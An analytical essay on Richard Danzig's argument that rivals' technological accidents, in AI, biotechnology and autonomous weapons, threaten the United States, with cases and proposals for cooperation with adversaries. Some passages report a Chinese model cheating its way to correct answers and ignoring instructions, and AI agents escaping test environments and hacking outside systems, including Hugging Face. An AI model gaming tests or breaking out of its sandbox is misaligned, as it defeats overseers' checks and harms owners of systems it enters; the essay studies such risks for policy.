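# Richard Danzig's argument that rivals' technological accidents are a shared security risk

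## Why military superiority does not protect against accidents

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* that having better technology than every potential adversary does not by itself make the United States secure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report in May 2018. It covers artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and autonomous systems, and the unintended harm they may cause. Danzig expects American forces to lose control of some of what they build, and rivals to do the same as the technologies spread. He concludes that Washington must work with its opponents to limit the damage.

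Danzig was Under Secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and Secretary from November 1998 to January 2001, according to SourceWatch's *Richard J. Danzig*. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that as Under Secretary he pressed the military's Joint Staff to pay more attention to biological warfare, which led to anthrax vaccination for some troops. He later advised the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies and sat on the board of the research organization RAND, whose *Leadership* page now lists him as a trustee emeritus.

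Danzig wrote the report for the national security community. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $260,000 for him to revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, and later $400,352 for him to take its ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad. Most of those readers took the pursuit of technological superiority for granted. Danzig accepts the reasons for pursuing it and does not ask them to stop, disputing only what superiority can achieve.

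### What counts as losing control

Danzig uses "loss of control" to mean a technology doing serious harm that its owner did not intend. He attributes it to accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. An accident may be as simple as a wrong estimate or a misread radar contact. Emergent effects are outcomes nobody designed, which arise when complex systems interact. In *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, a June 2018 Breaking Defense article based on an interview with him, Danzig gives the outbreak of the First World War as an example of such effects. Railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization had made war plans so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him it could not be done. Sabotage includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a machine-learning system learns from.

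In today's AI policy debate, "loss of control" mostly refers to AI systems that escape human control, a narrower meaning than Danzig's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among the recent legal frameworks that have brought the concept to policymakers' attention. Danzig regards a military AI that turns on its operators as one extreme case, and thinks plain error is far more likely.

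Danzig argues that even a well-funded and disciplined military should expect accidents because the new technologies are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. A complex system has more combinations of parts than its builders can test. If it is also opaque, its operators cannot see why it produced a given output. A novel system has no record of past failures to learn from, and an interactive one is exposed to other systems, including hostile ones, that its designers do not control. Danzig told Breaking Defense that military systems are also harder to test because a weapon will meet some enemy tactics for the first time in battle, whereas a self-driving car can practice on public roads.

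Theorists of "normal accidents" have long argued similarly that failures will arise from the interaction of a complex system's components even when each component is sound. The danger grows with tight coupling, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines as one action directly causing another, with little time or opportunity for a person to intervene. The same paper describes how a software malfunction in 2007 caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications as they crossed the international date line. The F-22 was among the most advanced fighters in the world, and the failure involved no enemy action.

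### The argument about deterrence

The first half of Danzig's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Technological superiority strengthens deterrence, because an adversary who expects to lose has less reason to attack.
2. Deterrence works on people who are choosing whether to attack. In Danzig's words it "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence."
3. The pursuit of superiority brings new technologies into service, and proliferation soon puts them in other hands, so that powerful systems interact more often and in more complex ways.
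4. Superiority can therefore grow while the risk of accidents grows with it.

The first two premises alone would show only that superiority does not change the risk of accidents. Danzig expects progress toward superiority to increase that risk. This stronger claim requires the third premise, much of which depends on what rivals do once they have the technology.

Of his three sources, the second premise also fits accidents and emergent effects better than sabotage. Sabotage is deliberate, so a state could in principle deter a saboteur whom it could identify and who had something to lose. It cannot deter accidents or emergent effects because there is nobody to threaten.

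The economist Thomas Schelling raised a deeper objection in 1960, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He argued that an accident does not itself cause a war, though it may trigger a government's decision to fight. That government must still consider retaliation, so deterrence applies to accidental war too. This seems right, and it means that superiority may help to contain what follows an accident, but it does nothing for people the accident has already harmed. Deterrence also works less well when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Danzig raised this problem in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that if a rival's AI system launched a cyberattack, he would not know whether the system had malfunctioned, whether something had escaped as if from a laboratory, or whether the rival intended the attack.

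John Steinbruner, who directed a security studies center at the University of Maryland, held that deterrence can itself be a source of danger. He wrote that Cold War militaries took precautions against unauthorized use of their weapons but subordinated them to deterring deliberate attack, and that the forces they built for deterrence made a massive accident possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), citing Danzig, applies this idea to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If such a system could defeat a great power's military, the consequences of losing control of it would be correspondingly severe, and the autonomy that made it decisive would also make it harder to control. The paper takes no position on how likely such a loss of control is.

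Danzig does not put a number on his risks either. He holds that nobody can reliably estimate them, and the history of weapons development gives him some support. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) points out that militaries may know the accident rate of a mature technology, but not that of one still in development. (Paul Scharre works at CNAS and hosted the launch of Danzig's report.) *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), proposes judging AI by how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. That is a sensible test, but if Danzig is right, nobody can yet apply it with any confidence. A defense secretary can learn from his report that superiority carries a hidden risk, but not whether a particular weapon is worth that risk.

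### Castle Bravo and the Patriot shootdowns

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was higher than estimated. The explosion was the largest the country has ever set off, and its fallout contaminated more than 600 people, according to Breaking Defense. The scientists were among the best in the world and had every reason to estimate the yield correctly. American military superiority over the Soviet Union could not protect against this accident, because the error was in the Americans' own prediction.

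The second case involves the Patriot, a much more automated air defense missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and other missiles. Its radar detects and identifies a target and passes the information to a computer control station, which manages the launch. According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as automated operation with a human override. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

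In the first incident, the computer classified the Tornado as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The Army then ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but a misunderstood order led one unit to switch automatic mode back on unintentionally, and a Navy pilot died.

Danzig's report describes the usual safeguard, keeping a human in the loop, as "of little and declining benefit," and the Tornado case shows why. An operator needs a reason to think the machine is wrong before overruling it. But Patriot crews see an aircraft only as the radar and computer represent it, so they must check the decision against the same information that produced the mistake, with very little time to question it. Better information may not be enough either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a tendency to favor a system's output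 even when other evidence contradicts it.

Danzig argues that the benefit of human judgment is declining because machines supply more and more of what commanders know. His most extreme example, from the ChinaTalk interview, is a president who has 30 minutes to respond to a reported nuclear attack. Nobody has seen a missile launch, so the president relies on satellite detections and models' interpretations of them, which may largely shape the decision. Danzig acknowledged that the president's sense of whether an attack is plausible at that moment could still be valuable.

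The second Patriot shootdown gives that concession some weight. The batteries had been taken out of automatic mode to restore human control, and the Navy pilot died after a unit had undone that change. This could be evidence that human control is fragile and depends on orders that tired people can misunderstand, but it could equally be evidence that the restriction was worth having. Two shootdowns are too few to establish how often operators prevent errors, because cases in which an operator rightly held fire get little attention.

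Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a less fatalistic account of the same events. It traces military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to software design and acquisition decisions that militaries made years or decades earlier, often by outsourcing the software to contractors and limiting input from the people who would use it. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* likewise blames needless complexity and poor management as much as technical flaws. Both accounts imply that many accidents are avoidable, which is in tension with Danzig's view that there is no apparent way even to keep the risks from increasing. But they fit well with his practical advice to design for failure from the start, because repairing a technology is so costly once people depend on it.

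### Whether competition makes accidents more likely

A country developing these technologies alone would still have accidents, so the argument so far does not depend on a race. Danzig has also made a version of the claim that competition makes things worse. In 2025, he told ChinaTalk that competition may cause "all kinds of bad acts" because people fear what their rivals will do.

Scharre thinks it is wrong to call this an AI arms race, as people usually do. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending, meaning more than 10 percent a year and sometimes 20 to 25 percent, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. One estimate put US defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That estimate is now old and does not show spending in 2026. Scharre's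 other objection, which is less dated, is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it does not go into weapons.

Scharre does think the competition is dangerous. He describes it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. This could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety, with militaries fielding systems before they finish testing them. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, an aerodynamic hazard for rotors. Vortex ring state later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more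 than completing the tests.

This is good evidence that haste leads to skipped tests and that skipped tests kill people. It is weaker evidence about foreign competition, because the deadline the manager mentioned concerned money. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes similar pressures at home, including program managers who oversell their projects to win resources and rivalry between the armed services. Competition does not always lead to carelessness. The US Navy's submarine force spent decades competing with the Soviet Union, yet Scharre notes that it has an extremely low accident rate, which he credits to rigorous procedures.

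Still, the Pentagon is calling for a rapid AI transformation, and the Carnegie paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks. Some testing rules may well be outdated, but the V-22 program is an obvious warning against thinking of testing mainly as a delay.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations weaken safety standards by using talk of a race with China to justify more risk than established safety engineering would allow. They compare AI with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union and proposed an upper limit for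 nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Since the United States set limits during that rivalry, competition with China is a poor excuse for not setting them for AI.

Much of Khlaaf and West's evidence concerns vocabulary. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It shows that the system meets a limit somebody has already set. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the targets, and that other proposals promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or attaching a probability. An official who reads "safety case" in its older sense could then approve a system that nobody has shown to be safe. Race rhetoric could lead to accidents in this way, though changes in definitions and procedures do not measure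 how many accidents have followed. Scharre, who is far more sympathetic to military AI, shares the worry about language and advises governments to avoid claiming there is an arms race because doing so may encourage others to take shortcuts.

Khlaaf and West differ from Danzig on quantifying risk. They want military AI to meet explicit limits, such as the strictest industrial safety level, at which a protective function may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Danzig doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the risks of the newest technologies. If he is right, many AI systems could not be shown to meet such a limit. Khlaaf and West would treat that as a reason to keep those systems out of critical military roles, whereas Danzig expects the military to field new technologies anyway and wants it to prepare for failures.

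## How a rival's accident becomes an American problem

The accidents described so far involved American forces, and better design or testing might have prevented some of them. The second half of Danzig's argument concerns accidents that begin in another country, and it adds three premises.

1. Rivals soon acquire what the United States invents.
2. They will probably handle it less carefully.
3. Some of the harm from their accidents will reach Americans.

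If all three are true, the United States could have a perfect safety record and still be hurt.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Danzig writes in his summary for CNAS that proliferation "almost invariably closely follows technological innovation." In his interview with Breaking Defense, he cited the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as precedents. No country kept a monopoly on any of them, and he wants planners to assume that rivals will steal or copy new technologies too.

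These precedents better support the claim that rivals follow "eventually" than the claim that they follow "closely." The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but China's first stealth fighter entered service more than three decades after America's. Satellites are an odd example, since the Soviet Union launched the first one. Danzig also notes that there are nine nuclear powers today, although many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. He credits arms control, though the difficulty of making bomb fuel must also have helped.

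Software is much easier to copy than a physical weapon. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, point out that someone who steals the design of a physical weapon may still lack the materials or factories to build it, whereas the stolen code of a cyberweapon is the weapon itself. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight AI model, because its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

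Danzig's report reprints a checklist from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny, its director at the time, used the checklist before launching new programs. It asks:

- how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and how long a terrorist group with al Qaeda's resources in the early 2000s would need;
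- whether Americans would regret having developed the technology if others obtained it, and whether any first-mover advantage would last;
- how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the program;
- whether defenses could come before the offensive capability, or at least alongside it;
- whether a different design could make the technology harder to steal, replicate or mass-produce;
- what red-team exercises, in which outsiders look for flaws in a plan, could help to answer the other questions.

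The question about regret is the most probing, but it depends on America's decision making a difference. If a rival would have developed the technology anyway, American restraint only delays its arrival.

In AI, that time is now short. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a comparison from May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models from all countries had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is somewhat longer in cyber capabilities, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

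GLM-5.3 is a good test of the IARPA checklist. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools entirely on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model also had strong abilities of this kind. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is not very different. The first-mover advantage lasted only months, though it was useful to defenders.

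The gap in computing power is far wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2.

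Horinger is not an isolated case. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they blame US export controls for much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up.

The two gaps affect the risk of accidents differently. A country with less computing power can run fewer AI systems at once and fewer large experiments, so it has fewer chances for an accident. But it could still have a dangerous one with a model only months behind the best, even without the world's largest data center. Danzig's premise therefore holds for what Chinese AI can do, but much less for the scale on which China can use it.

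The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* argues that the United States no longer leads in biotechnology. If so, some dangerous inventions will appear abroad first, and American research managers will not catch them with a checklist.

### Whether rivals are less careful

Danzig says other countries' safety standards are likely to be "less ambitious and less well funded than ours." This premise has the weakest evidence of any in his argument.

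In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe," Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that China is prone to technological disasters because it takes a lax approach to technological hazards and has often mismanaged crises. The record comes from other fields, but the argument could apply to AI because it is about institutions. An official who hides a disaster from superiors is a danger in any industry. Still, this evidence is indirect and does not show how carefully a Chinese AI company tests its models.

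Evidence from 2026 is more direct, and some of it supports Danzig. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, which had never recorded a stronger performance from an openly available model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. Fasano and colleagues add that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards against misuse.

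As a precaution, however, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to a limited group of trusted partners before publishing it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers had recently disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking into outside systems. Some of those agents came from the American companies whose practices Danzig's premise would lead one to trust.

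None of this directly measures what Danzig wrote about. Cheating on a test is not an accident, and a commercial model's behavior is only loosely related to how a military would test and use it. A fair comparison would use accident figures from the Chinese and American armed forces' use of similar systems, but neither government publishes them. The evidence gives some reason to worry about Chinese developers, but it does not establish that they are generally more careless than American ones.

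### When a country that is behind takes the gamble

Drexel and Kelley trace carelessness to a country's institutions. Stafford and colleagues use a mathematical model of two states competing to deploy a risky technology, and trace carelessness to a country's position in that race.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. Below level 3, the most capable version causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and a version one step down does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

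The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both sides −1. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much each side would hate to lose. It lies between 0 and 1, so both sides would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

The state that is behind gambles when losing would be very costly and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. The paper multiplies e by the performance of the level-1 technology, meaning the probability that deploying it ends the race one way or the other. Three outcomes are possible when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is intermediate and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough:

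- If the product is above a certain threshold, the laggard deploys immediately. The shared risk falls if it catches up.
- If the product is below that threshold but above 2δ₁, the laggard waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because both states deploy.
- If the product is no higher than 2δ₁, both states can wait until the technology is safe, and the risk is zero.

Catching up can reduce the danger because a state with more knowledge can get the same capability from a version it understands better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a laggard that gambles has an 11 percent chance of disaster (δ₀) if its attempt runs its course. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally capable at a 1 percent risk (δ₁).

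Making a technology safer can also make a race more dangerous. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can both hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the safer version. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent could raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start using a version they had avoided. Engineers call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because states may already be deploying their most dangerous technology.

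The main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, but the leader loses one reason to deploy early. When the harm is shared, the leader may deploy early to win before its rival causes a disaster.

China's AI industry looks like a capable laggard, months behind in its models and seriously short of computing power. If enmity is also high, the model implies that keeping China slightly behind could be more dangerous than either letting it catch up or leaving it so far behind that it gives up. This result is awkward for American policy, but Stafford and colleagues warn against applying it too generally. The race they model has a finish line, which competition in AI may not have. In their model, more enmity never makes a disaster less likely, and they suggest that reducing it may work better than adjusting the gap.

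The disagreement with Drexel and Kelley matters in practice because Washington can do little about Chinese carelessness if it comes from Chinese institutions, whereas American decisions are part of the cause if it comes from fear of losing.

### Which accidents cross borders

Danzig says others might accidentally release pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses or radiation that could harm Americans. His summary gives no examples, so the three that follow are illustrations added here.

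In 1977 an influenza strain that had circulated in the 1950s reappeared and caused a pandemic, which reached the United States within months. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* gives a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading hypotheses, though the matter is unsettled. Under either hypothesis, people released the virus by mistake and it spread far beyond its source. The origin of COVID-19 is more fiercely contested. The same chapter cites a 2024 survey in which most experts thought a natural origin likely, while roughly a fifth put the probability of some other origin above 50 percent.

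The Russian military released the NotPetya computer virus against Ukraine in June 2017. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled computers at companies including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya was an attack rather than an accident, so it illustrates only how harm can spread beyond a target. It also fits Danzig's account of proliferation, because it spread partly through EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost.

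Chernobyl is the obvious case of radiation crossing borders. After a reactor exploded there in April 1986, fallout spread over much of Europe, and a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Soviet secrecy delayed neighboring countries' efforts to protect people. The United States, however, received only traces of the fallout, so an international disaster does not always do much harm to Americans.

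Many serious accidents do not spread. Danzig's report, as Stafford and colleagues cite it, attributes more than 15,000 deaths on American soil to aviation accidents during the military's rapid modernization in the Second World War. Those crashes killed people near the aircraft. In 1966 the US military accidentally dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain. Two detonated on impact, but safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion. The Hoover Institution contrasts that accident with a self-reproducing bioweapon, whose effects might not stay near the point of release. Danzig's premise is strongest for things that copy themselves, such as viruses and some malicious software, and weak for most military hardware.

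AI could fall on either side of that line. A faulty targeting system might harm only the people near one battlefield, but an AI agent with hacking skills could reach foreign computers over the internet within minutes. Stix and colleagues say the possible harms from AI escaping human control include cybersecurity incidents, disruption of critical infrastructure, economic disruption, large-scale war and engineered pandemics. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists likewise expects AI to affect biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks, and warns that AI may leave people less time to respond.

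War is the least direct of these routes and perhaps the most serious. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI adviser that wrongly predicts an imminent attack by another state and recommends striking first. Its error could kill people abroad even if the software never left its own country. Danzig's doubts about keeping a human in the loop also apply here.

No publicly known AI failure has yet caused harm abroad comparable to that of the 1977 influenza, NotPetya or Chernobyl. The closest in kind came in 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and reached systems that their developers did not own. These incidents show that an AI failure can reach outside systems over a network, but not that a disaster will follow. They seem to fit what Stix and colleagues call a "deviation", an event that causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.

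### How much home safety can achieve

A calculation with invented figures shows how the premises combine. Suppose that the yearly risk of a serious accident is 1 percent in the United States and 3 percent in a rival state, and that half of the rival's accidents reach America. If the accidents are independent, the yearly chance that at least one harms Americans is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 2.5 percent.

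The table repeats the calculation after various safety improvements, then again assuming that only a tenth of the rival's accidents reach America.

| | Half cross the border | A tenth cross the border |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Home risk halved | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Rival's risk halved | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Home risk zero | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If half of the rival's accidents reach the United States, halving the rival's risk helps Americans more than halving their own. Even perfect safety at home would leave them with a 1.5 percent risk, which is Danzig's point in its simplest form. If only a tenth of the rival's accidents reach the United States, halving the risk at home helps more. The two reductions help equally when the risk from abroad equals the risk at home, which with these figures happens when one third of the rival's accidents reach the United States.

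A contagious pathogen could easily be above that line, while an aircraft crash would be far below it. For AI, nobody knows the share, and it probably differs greatly between a hacking agent and a targeting system. The Pentagon can order its own forces to retest a system but cannot order China's to do so, so a smaller improvement at home may still be a better use of resources. However, the calculation counts every accident as equally harmful, which understates the importance of rivals' safety if the accidents that spread furthest are also the worst.

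## The case for working with adversaries on accident risk

If a rival's accidents can harm Americans, some of the most useful safety work has to happen in countries that Washington does not control. In his summary for CNAS, Danzig writes that the United States "must work with its opponents to facilitate their control" of dangerous technologies and to reduce their risk of accidents. He understandably presents this as the most demanding of his proposals, as he is asking a military to help the forces it may have to fight.

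### What the United States can do alone

Danzig's other proposals do not require anyone else's agreement. He wants the Pentagon to shift some effort from preparing for deliberate attacks to planning for accidents. He also wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to choose designs that fail less badly and recover faster. Jackson's RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise treats resilience as a core element of a competitive AI strategy.

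One such design feature is an off switch. Danzig's example, in his interview with Breaking Defense, is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear program and had a built-in shutdown date. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was trying to do something similar for altered DNA in its Safe Genes program, such as by inserting genes that suppress the rest when a particular enzyme triggers them. A shutdown date does not stop software from spreading beforehand, and Stuxnet had reached computers far outside Iran well before its date arrived.

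Danzig claims only that such measures can "dampen the likely increase" in accidents and soften their effects. The measures also work best on technology that Americans own. An American off switch will not stop a pathogen from a Chinese laboratory. Vaccines and backup systems would reduce the harm, but only after the accident has happened.

### Five instruments

Danzig names five ways of working with opponents: agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. He does not describe in his summary how they would operate, so the examples here are illustrations, not his designs.

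Under an agreed reporting system, governments promise to tell each other about certain accidents quickly and in a set form. Prompt reports help people abroad protect themselves, which Soviet secrecy prevented after Chernobyl, and make governments less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A report on a laboratory leak could include the pathogen's genetic sequence and the likely date of exposure, and one on a runaway AI agent could list the systems it had entered and the steps for shutting it down.

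A state that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also call it an accident, so a bare denial is weak evidence. Handing over activity logs and a working shutdown command is more convincing, because an attacker could hardly do that without giving up the attack.

A reporting system also depends on somebody noticing the accident. CNAS (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the incident publicly. If so, OpenAI could not have reported the accident to the government during that week, and the government could not have passed the information on to Beijing.

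Shared controls are meant to prevent accidents. The best-known model is the permissive action link, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working without the right code. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches. The equivalent might be a common method of confining an agent during tests for AI, and a common design for containment equipment for laboratories. "Shared controls" could also mean joint control over a technology, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that for its best AI.

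With a common contingency plan, governments agree in advance on what each will do after an accident. For a pandemic, the plan might cover who sends virus samples to whom and whether exports of protective equipment continue. If an AI agent were spreading through foreign networks, officials would need to know which companies could disconnect it, who could order them to, and how long the armed forces would wait before treating the intrusion as an attack. Officials who improvised these decisions during the crisis could cause as much damage as the agent.

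Norms are shared expectations without legal force. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives an example from late 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to make nuclear decisions. This addresses the danger that a machine's error starts a war, but a president could keep the promise and still act on a machine's false warning. A norm for laboratories might require outside review before anyone makes a pathogen more contagious.

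Treaties are legally binding and can provide for inspections, but they are the slowest of the five to negotiate and can make accidents harder to report. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. An honest report would have revealed that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. This is a good reason to keep accident reporting separate from the enforcement of bans, so that a government can warn others without first admitting that it broke the law.

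### How much the nuclear precedent supports

Danzig's evidence that rivals can work together to reduce risk comes mostly from the Cold War. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear arms control took laborious negotiation and extensive verification and produced imperfect results, but on balance made the world safer. He points to hotlines, inspections, and the small number of countries with nuclear weapons.

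The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb, a goal Washington and Moscow shared. Cooperation on accidents requires each rival to change its own conduct, so the impressively small number of nuclear powers is little evidence that such cooperation would work.

Still, the treaty did require a bargain between the two superpowers. They worked it out between 1964 and 1966, according to McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary*, a 2023 study for the research organization CNA. The United States had been trying to set up a nuclear-armed NATO force, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. The bargain preserved the existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability. McDonnell considers this often overlooked step critical to the treaty that followed.

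Hotlines and permissive action links are closer to what Danzig has in mind, because both deal with error. The 1963 hotline let American and Soviet leaders communicate directly in a crisis. It did not prevent technical failures, but it gave leaders a chance to find out what had happened before they responded.

Danzig himself says that nuclear weapons were easier to contain than AI and gene editing. A bomb cannot think for itself, copy itself or change the code that controls it. Commanders also depend on computers, unlike bombs, for the information they use to decide whether to fight. Verification is also much harder for the newer technologies. Inspectors can count missiles and account for uranium, but a copy of an AI model fits on a portable drive, and gene editing uses equipment found in ordinary medical laboratories. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence for an AI hotline than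 for AI inspections.

### Starting with confidence-building measures

Governments that are not ready for a treaty can begin with confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They require little trust at the outset.

Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, describes how small steps might lead to larger ones. Independent scientists and arms control experts meet first, in Track 2 talks. Government advisers and former officials then join them, in Track 1.5 talks. After that, serving officials and military officers discuss which technologies each side fears and why. A government may also restrain itself unilaterally, hoping that its rivals will follow. Non-binding agreements come next, and treaties last.

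Klare suggests that the major powers exchange information on their protocols for letting machines make decisions. If Washington knew which Chinese systems could act without a human order, it could better judge whether an AI cyberattack was deliberate or a malfunction.

These contacts are easy to lose. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing a decade ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. NTI and two Chinese organizations held a Track 2 dialogue at the center in July 2026 to keep the experts talking. RAND thinks such contacts can decide whether cooperation is possible later. Earlier engagement helped the United States share permissive action links with the Soviet Union, while a lack of it hindered sharing with China and Pakistan,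 even though other circumstances tended to favor it.

### When rivals cooperate successfully

McDonnell compares the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty with two less successful attempts at cooperation. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies," under which American and Soviet aircraft would fly over each other's territory to confirm that neither side was preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected it two weeks later. A moratorium on nuclear tests began in 1958, after both sides had hurried through many last tests, and held for nearly three years. But the two governments could not agree on how to verify a permanent ban, each wanted to win over world opinion, and both faced domestic pressure to resume testing. The Soviet Union did so in September 1961.

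McDonnell concludes from these cases and international relations theory that cooperation is more likely to begin and last when neither side expects to gain or lose ground relative to the other, policymakers have long time horizons, and cheating is hard to hide. Even then, the results are usually modest, because successful agreements tend to preserve the existing balance of advantage.

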